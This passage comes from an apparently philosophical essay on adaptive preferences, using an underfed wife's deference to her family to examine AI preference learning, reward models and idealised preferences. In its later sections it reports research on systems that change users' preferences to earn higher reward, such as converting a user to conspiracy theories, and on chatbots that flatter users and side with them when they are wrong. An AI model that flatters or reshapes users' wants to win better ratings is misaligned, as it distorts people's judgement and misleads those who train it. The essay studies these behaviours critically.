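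Enoch argues that calling a preference less than autonomous isn't insulting, because the fault lies in the person's situation and perhaps in those who put her there. He adds that we can believe this about someone without announcing it. That is easier for a philosopher than for a government, which has to give public reasons for its laws. But a government can often give a different reason, such as that every citizen is entitled to enough food, and let each citizen decide what to do with it. The state then avoids telling a wife how to live, though she may still disagree about what it owes to wives.

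### If the diagnosis is wrong

An official who suspects that the woman's preference is distorted can respond in several ways, some of which do much more harm than others if he is mistaken.

| Response | If her preference is distorted | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Add options, such as a free meal at the clinic | She may discover that she wants more | She can decline, but may face new pressure from her family |
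| Give information | She can correct any false belief behind it | She hears what she already knew, and may feel patronised |
| Discount her preference in policy | Her contentment no longer excuses the custom | Officials ignore a sound judgement about her own life |
| Override it | She may be better fed | She loses the final say, and perhaps her best bargain |

A major advantage of adding options is that an official can do it without knowing whether a woman wants more food. A free meal helps a woman who has been hungry but saw no way to eat properly, and it may also change the mind of one who had stopped wanting more. If a clinic gives her rice to take home, her family will probably divide it in the usual way, whereas she can eat a cooked meal on the spot. New options can also hurt her. If the official offers her paid work, her in-laws may make her take it and hand over the wages. And a woman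 who would refuse an equal share of the family's food may refuse the meal too.

A reason to discount her preference is not a reason to dismiss everything she says. Suppose a survey finds that most wives in her district are content with how much they eat. An official can reasonably refuse to conclude that the custom is harmless, since they might say this even if it harmed them. It would be much worse to ignore the same women when they warn that their husbands will beat them if ration cards arrive in the wives' names. They know their husbands better than he does, and their contentment with small meals is no reason to doubt them about the danger. People who suffer injustice already have trouble getting officials to listen, and calling their preferences adaptive can give officials another excuse to ignore them.

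Overriding her preference requires the most confidence. Let p be the probability that it is distorted, b the benefit to her of overriding it if it is, h the harm if it isn't, and s the cost of taking the decision away from her in either case. Overriding does more good than harm only if pb > (1 − p)h + s, which means that

p > (h + s)/(b + h).

If b is 6 and h is 4, and we ignore s, the official needs to be only 40 per cent sure. If s is 3, he must be 70 per cent sure. If s is 6 or more, he shouldn't override her preference even if he is certain that it is distorted. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a correct diagnosis may not be enough. If she is about to die of hunger, b may be large enough to outweigh everything else. Even then, someone who regards her final say as a right, and not as one consideration to weigh against others, may refuse to overrule her.

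Overriding someone also makes a mistake harder to discover, especially if she has lost the means to object. The American government eventually rejected Mill's advice about the Mormons and passed increasingly harsh laws against polygamy. Women in Utah had been able to vote since 1870, and some reformers had hoped they would vote to end the practice. They didn't, and in 1887 Congress took the vote away from every woman in the territory as part of a law against polygamy. Injustice may well have shaped what many polygamous wives wanted, but losing their vote in territorial elections left them with one fewer way to object to what Congress had decided for them.

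## Whose preferences, and which of them, should guide an AI system that learns from people?

Suppose the underfed woman asks a chatbot to plan her family's meals for the week. She says the rice has to last until Sunday, and that her husband and sons should have as much as they like. The chatbot's developers face the same question about her preference as an official would, but they have to answer it in advance, for millions of people they will never meet.

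Most developers answer it partly through preference learning, which means training or steering an AI system by inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or statements. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, so that the answers people chose tend to score higher. Finally, they adjust the system until its own answers score well. According to Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, the dominant way to fit the scores is to assume that someone chooses answer A over answer B with probability

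e^(βR(A)) / (e^(βR(A)) + e^(βR(B))),

where R is the score and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If β is 1 and A scores one point more than B, people choose A 73 per cent of the time. They would do the same if the difference were two points and β were a half, so developers normally have to fix β before they can say anything about the strength of a preference. With β at 1, a woman who passes her husband the last helping on 99 nights out of 100 appears to favour passing it by about 4.6 points. A woman who would get a beating for keeping it might leave exactly the same record.

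### Telling wants from mistakes

The formula also assumes that mistakes are random. If the woman keeps the rice one night in a hundred, the formula treats that night as the mistake. But perhaps she is making a mistake on the other ninety-nine, because she wants to be healthy and wrongly believes that women need half as much food as men.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is quite general. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores the things the agent might do, and a planner p, which turns the scores into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the agent does in each situation, and looks for a pair of p and R such that p(R) = π. Such a pair exists for every possible R, because some planner will produce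 π whatever the scores are.

Suppose the woman always passes the last helping of rice to her husband. She might score passing it at 1 and keeping it at 0, and do whatever scores highest. She might instead score passing it at −1 and keeping it at 0, and do whatever scores lowest. Or she might score everything at 0 and pass the rice from habit. All three accounts predict the same behaviour at every meal. When the teenager chose philosophy over law, we could have learned where she ranked composing by making it available. Offering the woman an equal share wouldn't help in the same way, because if she took it, we would still have to decide whether she wanted it or was doing what she wanted least.

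Nobody takes the second account seriously, but preferring the simplest explanation gives us little reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure the account that appeals to habit is very simple, because it only lists what she does. A sensible account needs a longer program, which describes both what she wants and how people like her tend to go wrong. Reversing the sign of every score and having the planner seek the lowest turns a sensible account into its opposite, and adds almost nothing to the program. So the view that she wants nothing in particular is simpler than a sensible account, and the view that she wants illness is almost as simple as the view that she wants health. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because program length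 depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest.

Yet people do manage to work out what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest this is possible because people share assumptions that no amount of observation could supply, such as what counts as an irrational choice. They call these assumptions normative and conclude that a system that learns from behaviour needs some of them too.

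Researchers have since tried several ways to account for people's biases when a system learns their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with a built-in list of known human biases, which fail if the list leaves out an important one. Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a system could learn people's biases together with their preferences, but this also requires a prior assumption, such as that people are close to rational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models in which people do as well as they can with limited time and attention.

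These assumptions are reasonable for someone who takes a slow route to work or keeps putting off the dentist. They help less with the underfed woman, because people who disagree about her disagree about which assumption to make. If developers assume that adults mostly know what they are doing, the system will infer that she wants her husband to have the rice, but if they assume that nobody really wants to go hungry for a man who has had enough, it will infer that she is making a mistake. Her behavior at every meal will seem to confirm whichever assumption they build in.

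A chatbot can ask a woman what she wants, which someone watching her at dinner may not be able to do. Her answers are useful evidence, but answering is also a kind of behavior, and to interpret it we need a view about when people say what they want. A system that takes every answer as sincere will misjudge a woman who hides what she wants because her mother-in-law is listening.

### Current wants, better-informed wants or a good assistant

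Even if developers knew everything the woman wanted, they would still have to decide which of her wants the chatbot should serve. The simplest policy is to serve the preferences she has. The chatbot would then divide the rice as she asks, perhaps with a note about iron if she has said that she wants a healthy pregnancy. It would treat her as the authority on her own life, but it would also help her carry out a plan that leaves her hungry.

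The computer scientist Stuart Russell defended a more careful version of this policy in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. Russell defines a preference as the choice a person would make between two future lives if she could watch a sufficiently detailed film of each. This definition already idealises preferences mildly, since the woman has never seen a film of a life in which she eats with her husband.

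Uncertainty would make Russell's machine cautious. It would check with the woman before planning a week in which she gets half of what she needs, and it wouldn't conclude from one dinner that she dislikes food. But suppose her preference is adaptive. She watches both films with the tastes her upbringing gave her, and may find the wife who eats her fill selfish. Once the machine is sure of her preference, it has no further reason to be cautious. Russell's uncertainty is about what people prefer, but we could be certain of what the underfed woman prefers and still doubt whether it should guide anyone. Russell does recognise that preferences change, and that machines might change them.

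A bolder alternative is to aim at idealised preferences. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, imagines that Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would serve him better. Yudkowsky extends this idea to all of humanity, proposing that a superintelligent machine should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had done more of their growing up together. The machine should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

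Giving the woman correct information about iron is like giving Fred box B. The condition about growing up together goes much further, because it changes her history as well as her information. If she had grown up with women who eat with their husbands, she might have lost her preference, or they might have adopted it. If different people's extrapolated wishes still conflicted, the machine would have no instruction about her meals. The familiar objections to idealisation also apply, because the extrapolated woman may keep her old values or have become someone else. Nobody can carry out the extrapolation, so a chatbot that claimed to follow it would be acting on its developers' guess about what she would say. That guess is a poor reason to change her meal plan without telling her.

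Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject what they call the "preferentist" view, that an AI system should maximise the satisfaction of its user's preferences or of everyone's preferences combined. At the least, they deny that either aim should be basic. They object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that preferences vary with context, and that it is unclear what matching someone's preferences means once those preferences change. They think a system should instead meet standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

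We already expect something like this of a dietitian. If the woman asked for a meal plan, we would want the dietitian to say plainly that the plan leaves her short of food, suggest cheap sources of iron, and let her decide. The dietitian wouldn't need to know whether the woman's preference was adaptive, a sensible bargain or pure devotion. This is a great advantage for a chatbot, which can't find that out from a few messages. A standard for the role can also be public, so that people can object to it without proving anything about their own minds.

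However, someone has to agree on the standards. Her husband and in-laws will also live with the chatbot's advice, and they may want it to respect family customs. If the woman takes part in the negotiation, she may say the same, because her standards for a good assistant can adapt to her circumstances just as her preferences about rice can. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer methods based on fair agreement to simply adding up preferences. Such methods would let us ignore a bargain that she accepted because she had no power. But we would then have to decide which bargains are fair, and people who disagree about the custom will disagree about that too.

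Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, is one of the few writers on AI who mention preferences adapted to constrained circumstances, citing Sen. She recommends recording people's reasons as well as their preferences. If a rater prefers the smaller portion because "a good wife eats last", other people can at least dispute that reason, which they couldn't do if only her choice were recorded. Li also reports a study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI systems that differed from the developers' own. But she warns that such consultation requires a community to have the time and institutions for it, so the method may work worst for the people who most need it.

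### Who supplies the ratings?

OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors to write and compare answers when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. Developers have since added feedback from users and from other AI systems, but the woman may still have no part in training the chatbot that advises her.

Combining ratings from different people is a kind of voting. Freedman cites a proof from 2023 that the standard method implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting rule that favours whatever does best on average against all the alternatives. Suppose that developers show raters three answers to the woman's request. Answer A plans the meals exactly as she asked. Answer B does the same but adds that the plan leaves her short of iron. Answer C tells her to stop cooking until she gets an equal share. Suppose also that 55 per cent of the raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 45 per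 cent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A wins 55 per cent of its comparisons. But B wins 45 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 72.5 per cent, and gets the highest score. We may think B is the best answer, but it wins here only because the developers included C, a provocative alternative that nobody ranks first. Without C, A would have won.

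Recruiting a wider range of raters is fairer, but it doesn't correct distorted preferences. If developers recruited women from the underfed woman's village, many might choose A for the same reasons she would. If they recruited nurses from the city, more raters would choose B, but the village women could complain that outsiders were again deciding what was good for them.

People's circumstances also affect how much data they provide. *Whose Preferences?*, part of a set of teaching slides published at Stanford called *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, describes a hypothetical assistant that learns from academics' reviews of one another's papers. A senior professor with a light teaching load writes 800 words per review, while a postdoc who works sixty hours a week writes 400. A system that takes length as a sign of thoroughness will learn mostly from the professor, who will then find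 it more useful and give it still more data. In the slides' simple model, an initial advantage of 10 per cent grows to 40 per cent in fifteen rounds.

The slides recommend that an assistant normally respect what people want for themselves, but they let it override preferences that harm others, add up to a collective harm, or come from poor conditions such as fatigue and manipulation. The last exception makes sense for a reviewer who is too tired to be fair, but growing up poor and hungry is surely such a condition too, so the exception might apply to nearly everything the underfed woman asks for. The slides add that anyone who overrides a preference should explain and justify the decision and let the person appeal. A chatbot could do this much more easily by adding a warning to the meal plan than by quietly planning different meals.

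### Satisfying people by changing them

The chatbot can shape preferences itself, as well as respond to those that other people shaped. In *Human Compatible*, Russell pointed out that a program rewarded for clicks can succeed by showing people what they like, or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express this problem mathematically. Researchers usually model an AI system's task as a series of steps. At each step the world is in a state s, the system takes an action, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add a cognitive state θ, which covers whatever affects the person's evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change θ as well as s, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The same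 person may therefore score the same action differently at different times, and someone has to decide which scores count.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now hates the idea and scores it at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further exposure at 100. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0 and the system maximises the sum of his scores, using the preferences he has at each step. Converting him gains nothing over two steps but 100 over three, and the gain grows the longer the system runs. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, where the change can't be undone. If the person would give higher scores on average after the change than she ever could without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

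Making the system optimize only for short-term results removes some of these incentives but not all. A misleading headline gets a click immediately and loses the reader's trust only later, so such a system will use misleading headlines more often.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. We can try them on the underfed woman, using the invented scores from earlier. By her present preferences, her old life scores 6 and the reformed one 5. If she came to like the reform, the scores would be 2 and 8, and after years of sermons they would be 10 and 5. Suppose an assistant that talks to her every day could leave her as she is, coach her towards the reformed life, or preach the sermons, and that she would dislike both the coaching and the preaching at first.

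| Objective | What counts | What it favours for her |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment, by her preferences at that moment | The sermons, if the assistant looks far enough ahead |
| Final reward | Everything, by the preferences she ends up with | The sermons |
| Initial reward | Everything, by her preferences at the start | Her old life |
| Natural shifts | Everything, by the preferences she would have had without the assistant | Her old life, if the custom continues |
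| Constrained real-time reward | Each moment, but the assistant may not alter how her preferences develop | Her old life |
| Myopic reward | Only the next moment | Her old life |
| Privileged reward | Everything, by one set of preferences that the designer selects | Whatever suits the selected preferences |
| ParetoUD | Only changes that none of her possible selves would reject | Her old life |

The first two objectives reward indoctrination. Most of the others protect her from it by leaving her in the position the custom put her in. Using her initial preferences may not even prevent unwanted influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and keep him one, however miserable he was.

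Carroll and colleagues class coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward. This is the only objective in the table that could favour the reform, but only if the designer has already decided that the preferences she would have after the reform are the right ones.

The last objective, ParetoUD (for "unambiguous desirability"), is designed to avoid such decisions. A system may do something only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the options that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve on under one set without doing worse under another. It compares the options separately under each set, so nobody has to decide whether her 6 now means the same as her 6 later. But the test is very restrictive. Under her present preferences, doing nothing scores 6 and the reform scores 5, so the system can't carry out the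 reform. The preferences she would have after the sermons would also rule it out, even if nobody ever preached to her, because she could have come to have them. If the sermons would have taught her to want exactly the life she has, those preferences could even rule out iron-fortified rice that tastes the same and doesn't change anyone's portion.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they consider either encourages influence we would probably object to or is so cautious that the system may do nothing. They assume that the system knows exactly what the person wants and how her wants would change, so better data wouldn't remove the problem. But their framework can't directly represent a preference about how one's preferences should change. A woman who said "tell me the facts, but don't preach to me" would give a designer more guidance than any row of the table. This helps only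 if she has such a preference, and her upbringing may have taught her to welcome preaching instead.

### Steering preferences or keeping up with them

Two proposals from 2026 accept that AI systems will influence what people want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should ask how a system affects the development of people's preferences, not only whether it satisfies them. They think preferences have layers, from momentary urges to lasting values, and that people partly form them by acting, using tools and answering questions. If so, a chatbot that asks the woman to rate two meal plans may help create the preference it records. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to keep people's values coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation, and empowering when the future is uncertain.

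These aims can conflict. The underfed woman had conflicting preferences at twenty-five, but by forty her preferences were coherent and she endorsed them. A system that prioritized coherence and endorsement might have helped her reach that state sooner. Grounding in knowledge and protection from manipulation would count against doing so, but we couldn't apply the test of manipulation without knowing whether her mother's lessons were manipulative. Kanwal and Tran describe their task as one of control, and anyone who controls how other people's values develop needs at least as much justification as an official who supervises what one woman eats.

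Freedman worries about the opposite danger, that AI systems will keep people's values from changing. She imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field of AI had succeeded in building an AI system with their own values, and that everyone still relied on it. Retraining a large system whenever values change is expensive, so she proposes a cheaper way to update it.

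First, developers use many people's comparisons to learn a small number of basic scoring functions, and represent each person by the weight she gives each one. To respond, the system drafts several answers, a jury of these simulated people ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Later, developers ask new people a few of the old questions, work out their weights, and add them to the jury. Earlier research suggests that as few as ten comparisons can be enough to estimate one person's weights. Freedman tested the method on simulated people from three centuries. She gave three quarters of those from the sixteenth century a negative weight on equality, and 70 per cent of those from the twenty-first a strongly positive one. The result depended substantially on who sat on the jury and on the voting rule.

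The jury makes the voting visible, so a critic could check whether anyone like the underfed woman had a vote. But the method tracks changes in values whether or not they are improvements. Freedman notes that it works both forward and backward in time, so it would adapt to a society becoming more oppressive as readily as to one becoming less oppressive. The basic scoring functions also stay fixed, so if nobody in the original group cared about something, the method can't give it weight when someone begins to.

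### What chatbots do to users' judgments and wants

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues could cite only a few documented effects of this kind. One was sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter people and agree with them too much. They likened standard training on human ratings to the final-reward objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

Experiments have since measured how sycophancy affects people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer, on average, in 51 per cent of 2,000 online forum posts where the forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives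 with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that wasn't. Compared with the other group, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher in quality.

The higher ratings matter because developers train assistants on ratings. An assistant trained this way might tell the underfed woman that her devotion is admirable, and she might well prefer that answer to one about iron. But the experiment compared two chatbots and had no group that received no advice, and it measured intentions immediately after one conversation.

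Other results are more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested AI advice in an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The advice moved people's choices closer together instead of pushing them further towards their initial leanings, even though the chatbot was measurably sycophantic. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this convergence, and participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic version. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding about judgments. A chatbot can both inform and flatter people, and in most of these decisions the information mattered more, though it may matter less in a quarrel, where people can't look up who was right.

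Some of the effects are also brief. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a preregistered study of 200 American adults, people who thought through a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gave more priority to personal concerns than people who got AI material without a conversation. The difference had faded by the next task. A brief shift can still affect a decision made during it, but it is very different from a preference that lasts from childhood to old age.

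All these studies measured judgments or priorities. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, came closer to measuring what people want. In two experiments, they asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with an AI system or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. In the analysis of 944 people, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for the next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. Talking to the AI raised the share choosing AI even among people who had first asked for a human.

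The researchers also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day on randomly assigned topics. Before and after the trial, 981 participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI and, separately, with a human.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% before, 43.2% after | 82.6% before, 72.3% after |
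| Anything they liked | 24.9% before, 34.4% after | 80.5% before, 75.1% after |
| Non-personal | 20.2% before, 19.0% after | 83.1% before, 81.6% after |

This is good evidence that having personal conversations with a chatbot makes people more willing to have them again. It doesn't show what would have happened without a chatbot, because every group used one. The groups also differed at the start, although the researchers adjusted for this. More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or missed too many sessions. The researchers also didn't check whether participants actually talked less to their friends.

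A change of this sort isn't necessarily an adaptive preference. In the short experiments, people rated the AI's emotional support about a point higher after trying it, so their preferences may have changed because they learned that it was better than they had expected. Learning doesn't as easily explain why fewer people in the personal group would choose a human after a month, since talking to ChatGPT presumably taught them nothing new about their friends. Perhaps their friends seemed worse compared with something that is always available and never bored. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared chatbots that agreed with people to neutral ones and reports a change in that direction. To find out whether such a change is learning or adaptation, researchers could take the chatbot away for a few months and ask people again, as Elster suggested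 for the farm labourer who moves to the city.

Knowing that a chatbot may be sycophantic doesn't necessarily protect people from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real conflicts with a chatbot, and some were told that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those people trusted it less and thought it less objective, but the warning didn't reliably reduce its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make up with the other person. The influence apparently persisted even though they knew about it, at least in general terms, so it may not count as covert in Colburn's sense. A chatbot that praised the underfed woman's sacrifice every evening could carry the same warning and still make her prouder of going hungry.
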